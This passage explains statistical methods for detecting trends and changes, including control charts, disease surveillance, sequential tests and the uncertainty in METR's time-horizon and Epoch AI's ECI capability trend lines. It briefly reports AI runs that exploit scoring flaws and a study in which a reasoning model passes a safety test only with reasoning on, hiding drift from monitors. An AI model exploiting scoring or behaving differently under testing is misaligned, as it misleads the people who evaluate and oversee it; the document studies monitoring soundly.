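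Beaulieu and colleagues showed the danger of ignoring autocorrelation in real temperature records. When they deliberately left it out, their method found several changes in the warming rate after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. The same mistake may affect the best-known estimate of how long ecologists must watch an animal population to detect a trend. In *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, White (2019) took 822 populations with at least 35 years of annual counts and ran a regression on every shorter stretch of each record. On average, stretches had to be 15.9 years long for 80% of them to show a significant slope, and 72% of the populations needed at least ten years. White found that strongly autocorrelated populations needed fewer years, but the rule of Weatherhead and colleagues implies that they need more. Regression that doesn't correct for autocorrelation can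 mistake a slow drift for a trend, so some of White's early detections were probably false alarms, and the true minimum times are probably longer.

The variance of counts is especially easy to underestimate. The usual starting point is the Poisson model of independent events, whose variance equals its mean. Bursts of news coverage probably make AI incident counts overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than this model predicts.

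Horton, Kim and Saitz (2007), in *A cautionary note regarding count models of alcohol consumption in randomized controlled trials*, used simulations to measure how often a Poisson model finds a false difference between groups. They repeatedly drew two groups of 100 people from the same distribution, with an average of five drinks a day, and tested for a difference at the 5% level. The model found a false difference 5% of the time when the variance was also five, 22% when it was 13, 47% when it was 40, and 58% when it was 70. In a real trial of counselling for hospital patients who drank heavily, the Poisson model gave a probability of 1.8% that chance alone would produce so large a difference between the groups, while seven other methods gave 46% or more.

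The remedy is to let the data determine the variance. An analyst can keep the Poisson model but calculate the standard error from the scatter of the readings, or use a negative binomial model, in which

variance = λ + θλ²

where λ is the mean and θ measures the extra variation. Both kept false alarms between 4% and 6% in the overdispersed simulations of Horton and colleagues. *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* found that misapplied Poisson models can raise false alarms as high as 55% or suppress them entirely, and recommends similar corrections.

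The negative binomial formula also shows why a larger database may not be less noisy. The noise relative to the mean is √(1/λ + θ), and a larger count shrinks only the 1/λ term. If θ is 0.09, the noise never falls below 0.3, however many incidents the database records. With an average of 326 incidents a month, a Poisson model would put the noise at 0.055. An analyst who trusted that model and also ignored autocorrelation would expect to detect 20% yearly growth after one year, but it might take nearly four.

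### When the test finds nothing

Suppose the invented count really grows by 20% a year, but the analyst has only one year of data. The standard error of the yearly slope is then 0.41, more than twice the slope, and the test detects the growth about 7% of the time. It would find a trend about 5% of the time even if there were no growth, so a result of "not statistically significant" is almost no evidence about whether the count is growing. With two years of data, the chance of detection is still only 23%.

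The confidence interval is more informative than the result of the significance test. If the estimated slope after one year were exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from a fall of 56% a year to a rise of 127%. Reporting only "no significant trend" would be correct, but it would give a misleading summary of what the analyst knows. A significant result from so short a record would also be misleading, because the estimated growth would have to exceed 127% a year to pass the test, more than six times the true rate.

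Climate scientists kept these ideas apart when they discussed the recent warming. Beaulieu and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out a small change. Grant Foster said in Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* that researchers agreed the rate was higher than before, but "we couldn't prove that statistically." Lenssen adds a reason for caution from climate models. Their simulations warm on average by 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 and 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, but individual simulations vary so much that the two sets of rates overlap. An acceleration in the models' average can therefore be hard to see in a single simulation, or in the single record we have of the real climate.

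Trends take far longer to detect when the data include rare, extreme events, as the record of wars shows. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) examined 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 6 years before 1940 and every 13 years afterwards, which many scholars take as a sign of a lasting peace. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the post-war period. The sizes of wars follow a distribution with so many extreme values that its theoretical variance is infinite, so long quiet runs are normal. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years to be distinguishable from chance. Clauset concludes that the risk may have fallen, but not dramatically. Trends in AI harm,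 measured by money lost or people hurt, could be hard to detect for the same reason if a few disasters accounted for most of the total.

Waiting for a statistically significant trend can do more harm than a false alarm. *Population ecology and the management of whale watching operations on a data-deficient dolphin population* estimated that the population was changing by about 1.8% a year, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The study could reliably detect only changes of 13% a year or more. Detecting a decline of 1.8% a year with 95% power would take 15 years of annual surveys, by which time about a fifth of the dolphins would be gone. At 80% power, it would take 12 years.

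## How can a monitor raise an alarm while the data are still arriving?

Regression and the Mann-Kendall test analyze a finished record. Someone who may have to act, like the managers of the dolphin population, needs a rule that checks each reading as it arrives and raises an alarm once the evidence of a change is strong enough. Factories have used such rules, known as control charts, for about a century to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Health agencies use related methods to spot disease outbreaks.

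### Three control charts

Each chart first converts a reading into z, its distance from the baseline average in standard deviations. The Shewhart chart, named after the engineer Walter Shewhart, raises an alarm when z is above 3 or below −3. It checks each reading separately, so five moderately high readings in a row don't raise an alarm.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps a running average that favours recent readings:

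E = λz + (1 − λ) × previous E

With λ at 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the alarm limit can be about 0.98 instead of 3.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

This version detects a rise, and a second sum on −z detects a fall. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains the two adjustments. A plain sum of deviations wanders further from zero over time even if nothing changes, so the rule subtracts k from each reading to pull the sum down. It also resets negative sums to zero, because otherwise a long period without change would build up a deficit that a real rise would have to cancel first. The best k is half the shift one wants to detect, and no other chart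 with the same rate of false alarms detects a shift of exactly that size faster. The usual choice of k = 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, tries all three on 15 simulated readings. The true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth reading. No reading reaches the three-sigma limit, so the Shewhart chart misses the change. The EWMA fires at reading 10 and the CUSUM, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, at reading 12:

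| Reading | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The sum also gives a rough date for the change, which is the reading after S was last zero. In this example that is reading 2, six readings too early, because a few high values before the change kept the sum just above zero.

A chart's average run length is the average number of readings before it raises an alarm. It should be long while nothing changes and short afterwards. The textbook calculates it for charts that look for shifts in both directions:

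| True shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, three-sigma limits | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM needs about 10 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the Shewhart chart needs 44. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is quicker only for very large shifts, and many factories run both.

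A CUSUM offers the same gain for the invented monthly count that rose from 100 to 115 with noise of 10. An alarm threshold of 130 gave one false alarm every 62 years and took an average of 15 months to detect the rise. By a standard approximation that Bourazas gives, a CUSUM with k = 0.75 and h of about 3.3 would have the same false alarm rate and detect the rise in about five months.

### What the run lengths assume

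These run lengths hold only if the monitor knows the baseline average and noise exactly. In practice it estimates them, often from few readings. The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compares each count with the previous seven and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations above their average. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, calculate that so short a baseline gives a 1.55% chance of a false alarm per reading, compared with 0.13% if the average and noise were known exactly. With monthly readings, a twelve-month baseline would lower the chance to about 0.75%, or one false alarm every 11 years, compared with one every 62 years at the 0.13% rate.

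The three-sigma rule is even less reliable when counts are small. In an example from Allévius and Höhle, the seven baseline counts are all ones and twos, and the rule has a false alarm rate of 9.5%. Rare kinds of AI misuse would produce similarly small counts. A limit taken from a Poisson or negative binomial distribution avoids the problem.

Autocorrelation can also make false alarms more frequent. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings on average gives one every 38 when the autocorrelation is 0.5. The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the one before and chart only the prediction errors. That restores the false alarm rate but weakens the signal. At an autocorrelation of 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the readings becomes a shift of only about 0.58 standard deviations in the errors.

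### How a rolling baseline absorbs growth

Control charts came from factories, where the machine has a correct setting and the baseline doesn't change. A count of AI incidents has no such setting, so a monitor may be tempted to compare each month with the previous twelve.

Suppose a count grows by 2% a month and its noise has a standard deviation of 20%. The average of the previous twelve months reflects the level 6.5 months ago, so the newest month is about 13% above it, or 0.65 standard deviations. This gap never widens, because the average rises with the count. A three-sigma Shewhart chart that used this average as its baseline would raise an alarm in about 1% of months, or once every eight years or so, and by then the count would be nearly seven times as high.

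At this gap, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 rises by only 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15 a month, so without noise it would take about 33 months to reach the limit of 5. Noise shortens the average wait to about 22 months, because a few high months can push the sum over the limit early. The gap from a fixed baseline instead grows by 0.1 standard deviations a month, reaching 1.5 in the fifteenth month of growth, when the CUSUM raises an alarm.

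The figures in the table are months since the growth began, again without noise. The first is 42 rather than 33 because the gap takes a year to reach its full 0.65.

| Baseline | Gap after two years of growth | Month of the alarm | Rise in the count by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous 12 months | 0.65 | 42 | 130% |
| 12 months, leaving out the latest six | 1.25 | 16 | 37% |
| Fixed at the level before the growth | 2.4 | 15 | 35% |

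In this example, leaving out the latest six months makes a rolling baseline almost as quick as a fixed one. The only drawback is that the monitor needs a longer record before it can start.

Some tests of AI models compare each version only with the one before it, which is the shortest possible rolling baseline. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change between consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that exceeds a chosen threshold, 10 percentage points in its example. This definition misses a decline made up of steps smaller than the threshold. The paper also suggests standard change-point methods for finding shifts along a sequence of checkpoints, and detecting such a decline would require one that accumulates evidence.

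### How disease surveillance handles messy counts

Counts of infections have most of the defects of AI incident counts, and health agencies have monitored them automatically for decades. The Farrington method dates from 1996. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, describe it as the method of choice at European public health institutes. Every week, for each infectious organism, it does the following:

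1. It collects counts from the same time of year in past years, for example weeks 42 to 48 of each of the last five years when the current week is 45. This deals with seasonality.
2. It fits a regression for the logarithm of the expected count, with a trend if the data support one, and lets the variance exceed the Poisson value.
3. It finds past weeks whose counts were far above the fitted line, gives them less weight and fits the line again, so that old outbreaks do not raise the bar for new ones.
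4. It predicts the current week's count and an upper limit, and raises an alarm if the actual count is above the limit.

Step 3 matters because an outbreak in the baseline can keep the rule from detecting the next one. Salmon and colleagues ran the EARS rule on German counts of *Salmonella* Newport, which surged in 2011 because of contaminated sprouts. Just after the outbreak, the alarm limit was so high that the rule would have missed a smaller outbreak.

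But the Farrington method gave too many false alarms. In *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2012), Noufaily, Enki and colleagues blamed two features in particular. The method used few baseline weeks, and it reduced the weight of high weeks so readily that it underestimated the noise. Their revision, published in full in 2013, uses every week of the past years and adds a seasonal term with ten levels. It reduces the weight of only far more extreme weeks and calculates the limit from a negative binomial distribution. It also leaves out the most recent 26 weeks, so that an outbreak under way does not become part of its own baseline.

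The revised method also fits a trend every time, even one that is not statistically significant, because dropping and restoring it made results jump from week to week. A count that has grown by 2% a month for years would raise no alarm, because the fitted line predicts the growth. This is right for outbreaks, since a method that ignored trends would flag many organisms week after week for changes everyone already knew about. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013) found significant rises in 655 of 2,254 organisms and significant falls in 683, in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*. An AI misuse monitor built on the same lines would catch a sudden wave of cloned-voice scams but miss a steady increase. To catch the increase, it would have to report the fitted slope as well as the alarms.

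The Farrington method also tests each week separately, without accumulating evidence across weeks. For small but lasting rises, Salmon and colleagues recommend a CUSUM designed for counts. It replaces z − k with the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the count if the average has risen by a chosen factor divided by its probability if the average has not risen. For *Salmonella* Newport, they set the factor to 2 and chose a limit that kept the chance of a false alarm within a year below 10%.

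### Watching many indicators at once

A monitor of AI misuse might track 50 counts covering different kinds of abuse and different countries. If each has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm every month, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22% in a month and 95% in a year. Higher limits would again delay the detection of real changes.

The English system faced this problem on a much larger scale, with more than 3,300 organisms. It ranks them by an exceedance score:

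score = (observed count − expected count) ÷ (upper limit − expected count)

A score of 1 or more triggers an alarm. An organism with an expected count of 100, a limit of 130 and an observed count of 145 scores 1.5. A rarer organism with an expected count of 4, a limit of 10 and an observed count of 16 scores 2, so it ranks higher. Epidemiologists review a short list from the top. Enki and colleagues argue that a correct ranking is more important than hitting an exact error rate, because it directs attention to the most unusual counts.

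Public Health England later monitored more than 12,000 daily series of symptoms reported to doctors and helplines. Its staff assessed the risk behind each alarm and acted on a minority of them. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for Daily Syndromic Surveillance Aberration Detection* (Noufaly, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) tested three methods on simulated versions of such data. Among the methods with few false alarms, the revised Farrington method classified days most accurately, while a method the agency already used detected more outbreaks, typically two to three days earlier. The better choice depends on whether missed outbreaks or wasted investigations do more harm.

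Another approach limits the share of alarms that are false, called the false discovery rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the indicators by p-value, which is the probability of so extreme a result if nothing has changed. With 50 indicators and a target of 5%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.001, the next with 0.002, the next with 0.003 and so on. It then finds the last one within its limit and flags it along with everything before it. If the five smallest are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0025, 0.007 and 0.02 and the rest are above 0.05, it flags three indicators. A limit of 0.001 for every indicator, which guards against even one false alarm, would flag only the first.

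*An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* uses the false discovery rate with a CUSUM for each region, adding the counts of neighbouring regions to strengthen the signal. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of a language model. Another model reads paired samples of their answers and describes possible differences in plain words. A blinded test on fresh samples checks each proposed difference, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to 5%. Without that correction, some false differences would pass the test by chance if the model proposed enough of them.

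### Estimating the time since the last change

A control chart gives a yes-or-no signal. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for every possible time since the last change, which they call the run length (a different quantity from a chart's average run length). With each new reading, the current run either grows by one or drops to zero. The analyst has to supply the chance of a change before each reading, known as the hazard, which plays the same part as *q* in Massey and Wu's experiments with urns. The algorithm then weighs two kinds of explanation:

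- An existing run continues. Its weight is its previous probability × (1 − hazard) × the probability of the new reading, given the earlier readings in that run.
- A new run starts. Its weight is the hazard × the probability of the new reading when nobody knows the new level.

Dividing each weight by the total gives the new probabilities. Suppose the count that has long averaged 100 with noise of 10 changes level about once in 60 months, typically by about 30. One reading of 130 raises the probability of a recent change to 24%. If the next reading is also 130, the probability rises to 95%, and if it is 100, it falls to 4%. A Shewhart chart with its limit just below 130 would have raised an alarm at the first reading in both cases.

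The probabilities also help with forecasting. An analyst can make one forecast for each possible run length and average the forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its run length. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) notes that this averaging makes the prediction robust to changes.

The usual version assumes that all readings within a run come from the same distribution, as *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out. A slow, steady rise violates this assumption, so the algorithm may treat the rise as a series of small jumps or as a flat stretch with more noise. An analyst can give each run its own slope, but then needs more readings to recognise a new run. The hazard is also hard to choose for AI, because there are so few past changes to estimate it from.

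### Tests that allow constant checking

Ordinary significance tests assume that the analyst checks the data only once. If someone tests a growing record with no trend at ten evenly spaced points, using the 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% with unlimited checking. Anytime-valid methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below the chosen level, however often the analyst checks.

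A monitor can bet against the claim that nothing has changed and raise an alarm when its winnings are large enough. Suppose a model normally breaks a certain rule in 10% of test answers, and the monitor is testing whether the rate has risen to 30%. It starts with a stake of 1, then multiplies the stake by 3 after each violation (30% ÷ 10%) and by 7/9 after each other answer (70% ÷ 90%). At the normal rate the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet gains nothing on average, whenever the monitor stops. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20 if the rate hasn't changed, so an alarm set at 20 has at most that chance of being false, however long the monitor runs. If the rate has risen to 30%, the stake typically grows a thousandfold in about 45 answers.

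The change might start at any time, though, and by then a bet placed at the beginning may have lost nearly all its stake. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by placing a new bet of 1 at every reading and adding up all the stakes:

M = multiplier × (previous M + 1)

If the alarm goes off when M reaches 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 readings. A CUSUM on the same ratios tracks the most successful bet instead of the sum of all the bets.

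The method does not require knowing the shape of the noise. Shin and colleagues apply it to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assume only that no margin exceeds 80 points, and they look for a change in the average margin from −1 or lower to above +1. They set the limit to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons. The alarm went off during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

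The guarantee holds only if the expected value of the next reading is no higher than the baseline, whatever the earlier readings were. Autocorrelation in incident counts violates this condition, so the analyst still has to correct for it. The guarantee also covers only the average time between false alarms. Shin and colleagues show how to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but then the delay in detecting a change grows with the length of the record before it.

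Researchers have started to use sequential tests on AI systems. *E-valuator* (2025) applies them to verifiers, which judge the work of AI agents, and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends the betting approach to unstructured data. These are favourable cases because a deployed system can produce thousands of readings a day. A monthly incident count would take 83 years to produce a thousand readings, so the same methods would take much longer to raise an alarm.

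Even with plenty of readings, a monitor needs to know how noisy they are and whether the test can reveal the change at all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) examines changes in models after release, which outsiders can detect only from behaviour. The study induced drift of known size in two small open models to check a test that reports its own precision. Its most important finding is that a model that reasons before it answers may pass a safety test with reasoning on and fail it with reasoning off. A monitor that always tests in one setting could therefore record no change while the model drifts. It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as completely in larger models.

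### What an alarm costs

People have to choose the threshold for each of these methods. Burkom (2003), writing about systems to detect biological attacks, requires that investigators be able to handle the number of alerts. The table assumes monthly readings and uses Bourazas's limits and approximation for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 that looks only for a rise.

| Alarm limit h | Average time to a false alarm | Average wait after a rise of one standard deviation |
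|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 50 months | 4.8 months |
| 3.5 | 200 months | 7.4 months |
| 5.1 | 1,000 months | 10.5 months |

Making false alarms 20 times rarer roughly doubles the time it takes to detect a real rise. If a real rise comes about once in five years, the lowest of the three limits is best when a false alarm does less harm than about three months of delay, and the highest is best when it does more harm than about 13 months of delay. An agency should therefore choose a low limit if it answers an alarm by reading some case files, and a high one if it answers by restricting a product.

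It can also do both in turn. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) proposes collecting data as fast as possible after a CUSUM alarm, until the alarm clears or the operator stops the process. An AI developer could run extra tests when a low limit is crossed, which is much cheaper than delaying a release.

Fixed baselines have a drawback too, because they become outdated when the thing measured changes. If the number of AI users doubles while the rate of misuse per user stays constant, the count of misuse will double, and a CUSUM against the old level will raise repeated alarms. Dividing by the number of users solves that problem when the number is known. Changes in the share of cases detected are harder to correct for. In 2011, during a dangerous outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany, reported infections with *Campylobacter*, a different bacterium, also rose. Salmon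 and colleagues attribute the increase to doctors testing more patients for many gut infections, but the reporting system recorded only positive results, so nobody could adjust for the number of tests.

Refreshing the baseline every January from the previous year's average is a workable compromise. With steady growth of 2% a month and noise of 20%, a CUSUM restarted each January would still raise an alarm in October if the count followed its trend exactly. The monitor should also keep the original baseline on the chart, because yearly refreshes would otherwise hide how far the count had moved in total.

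## How are AI capability trend lines built, and how uncertain are they?

Control charts and trend tests for infections use counts, but AI capability trend lines use estimates from a statistical fit, so a change in the fit can look like a change in the AI models. The two best-known capability trend lines are the time horizon, from the Berkeley non-profit METR, and Epoch AI's ECI.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

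Ordinary benchmarks make poor trend lines because models soon score close to the maximum, and scores on a harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. METR puts tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one of the original task collections has 66 tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, while another has problems that can take an expert eight hours.

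METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR was fairly confident only that the rate was between one and four doublings a year. In the full paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but warned that the trend might change.

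To estimate a model's time horizon, METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

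METR then runs an AI agent six times on every task. The agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs that exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α rises with the agent's ability, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right side equals 0, and the 80% horizon is the task length at which it equals 1.39.

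The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025 that the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.4, so the odds of success fell by only a third with each doubling of task length. Because the curve is so gentle, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. Five more percentage points of success on tasks near the 50% mark would lengthen the horizon by about 40%.

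An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance across two-hour tasks as a group, but not on each one. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra tasks would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than extra runs of the same tasks, as in the test by Zhou and colleagues.

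### What the intervals cover

METR calculates its uncertainty intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much the result would change if the tasks had been different. Holmes and Schmitt (2026) explain the procedure in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, using a set of 50 mathematical programming problems. For each model, they randomly draw as many problems as the model attempted, putting each one back after drawing it, so some problems appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the curve to this sample, repeat the process 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 90% of the horizons.

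METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling task families (groups of similar tasks), tasks and runs, so they show how far a model's horizon might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Two models tested on the same tasks share part of this error, so their intervals can overlap even when one is clearly better. To compare them, an analyst should bootstrap the difference between their horizons.

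| Model | Version of the task set | 50% horizon | Interval | Upper bound ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.1 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.1 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

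Adding long tasks can narrow the uncertainty in an estimate, as the two results for Opus 4.5 show. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 had a wider interval than Opus 4.5 had on the old tasks. In Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the METR researcher David Rein says, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

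### Why the newest readings are the least certain

Estimating the 50% horizon requires some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. When the model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% only beyond the data. This is called saturation. Suppose a hypothetical model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, the longest tasks take 16 hours, and a logistic curve passes through its success rates at both lengths.

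| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 8.5 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 50 hours |
| 70% | 1,250 hours |

With 20 tasks of that length, chance alone would typically move the success rate by about 11 percentage points. A model with a true rate of 60% could easily score 50% or 70%, so its estimated horizon could be from two working days to more than seven working months. The error is also lopsided, because the upper bound rises much faster than the lower bound falls.

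The Opus 4.6 interval has this shape, and the next model to set a record exceeded the range of the test. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. When METR added the model in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The last few points strongly influence a trend line and would show any recent change in slope, but they have the widest intervals.

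Analysts can narrow the range by assuming that every model's curve has the same steepness and estimating it from all the models together. If β were fixed at 0.4 and only the 16-hour tasks were used, success rates of 60% and 70% would give horizons of 32 and 69 hours instead of 50 and 1,250. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a shared steepness predicted held-out results better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. But the assumption matters most for a new model that can already do most of the tasks, and the data for such a model provide the least evidence about whether the assumption holds.

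Another option is to track the 80% horizon. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that Mythos Preview exhausted the tasks only at the 50% level. The 80% horizon has more room to rise before the tasks run out, though faulty tasks distort it more. If scoring errors made 10% of tasks impossible to pass, a model would have to solve about 89% of the others to score 80% overall.

The lasting fix is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. If four people each attempt a 40-hour task, METR must pay for 160 hours of skilled work to time one task. emptysqua.re's *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that people in the original study ran out of time after eight hours. In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26. The extra tasks narrowed the interval, but the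 interval does not include the error in those estimates.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post whose full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The updated set includes tasks with much longer estimated human times, which again leaves some room to measure more capable models. According to a report in The Information, summarized in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

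### Errors in the human times

On a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every human completion time by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in human times widened the intervals of the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who give up would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

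METR also thinks its times are probably too long because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does the same work every day. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that these people are also a very small and biased sample. Both criticisms weaken the claim that a model can do a professional's five-hour task, but they affect the doubling time only if the bias differs between short and long tasks.

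ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and the estimated times for long tasks could be consistently too high or too low, which might bias the trend. Suppose two models released a year apart have measured horizons of one hour and eight hours, which is a doubling time of four months. If the estimated times for long tasks are 50% too high and those for short tasks are correct, the second horizon is really 5.3 hours and the doubling time is five months.

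Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with short tasks. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes a human. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A slight improvement can therefore carry a model across much of this range, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was in this range, so part of the trend's rise after it was easy to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth.

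### How the ECI joins different benchmarks

The ECI does without human times. It connects benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them, using item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI, the fit assigns each model one number for capability (θ), and each benchmark a difficulty (b) and a steepness (a). In its simplest form, the formula is

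expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), and has nothing to do with the σ that stands for noise. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and near 0% or 100% when the two are far apart. METR's curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of human time in place of b.

Here is a tiny case with three models and two benchmarks.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
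|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

Let a be 1 for both benchmarks and set A's capability to 0. A scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its difficulty is also 0. B scored 88% there, and σ(2) = 0.88, so B's capability is 2. B scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which is σ(−1), so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. C scored 73% there, which is σ(1), so C's capability is 4. The fit places C four units above A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark, and predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

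C can be compared with A only through B. If B had scored 32% on the hard benchmark instead of 27%, the estimate for C would be about 0.25 lower, even with the same result for C. The actual index uses around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, so most comparisons have many links and one odd score has less effect. All the values are also estimated together, so new results can shift the estimates for old models.

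The scale has no natural unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every a, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI's original estimate of progress was 0.6 units a year, while the slopes of the published index are 6 and 14 points a year. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of two slopes, so that ratio summarizes a change in pace better than a number of points does.

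The index loses precision when few benchmarks are hard enough for the best models. If C had scored 95% on the hard benchmark, its capability would be 5.9. Two more points would raise it to 6.5, more than six times the effect of two points near the middle of the range. With 400 questions, the sampling error in C's capability is 0.10 at a score of 50%, 0.23 at 95% and 0.50 at 99%. Errors in the answer key do more harm, because if 3% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 97%. When C scores this high on the hard benchmark, the easy ones provide almost no information about it, and its place on the index depends on the available hard tests. If most of those test programming, the index measures mainly programming ability among the best models.

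Anthropic builds its internal index, AECI, the same way. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies a model's abilities, that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, and that results depend on how testers run the benchmarks.

### Bending a line without a better model

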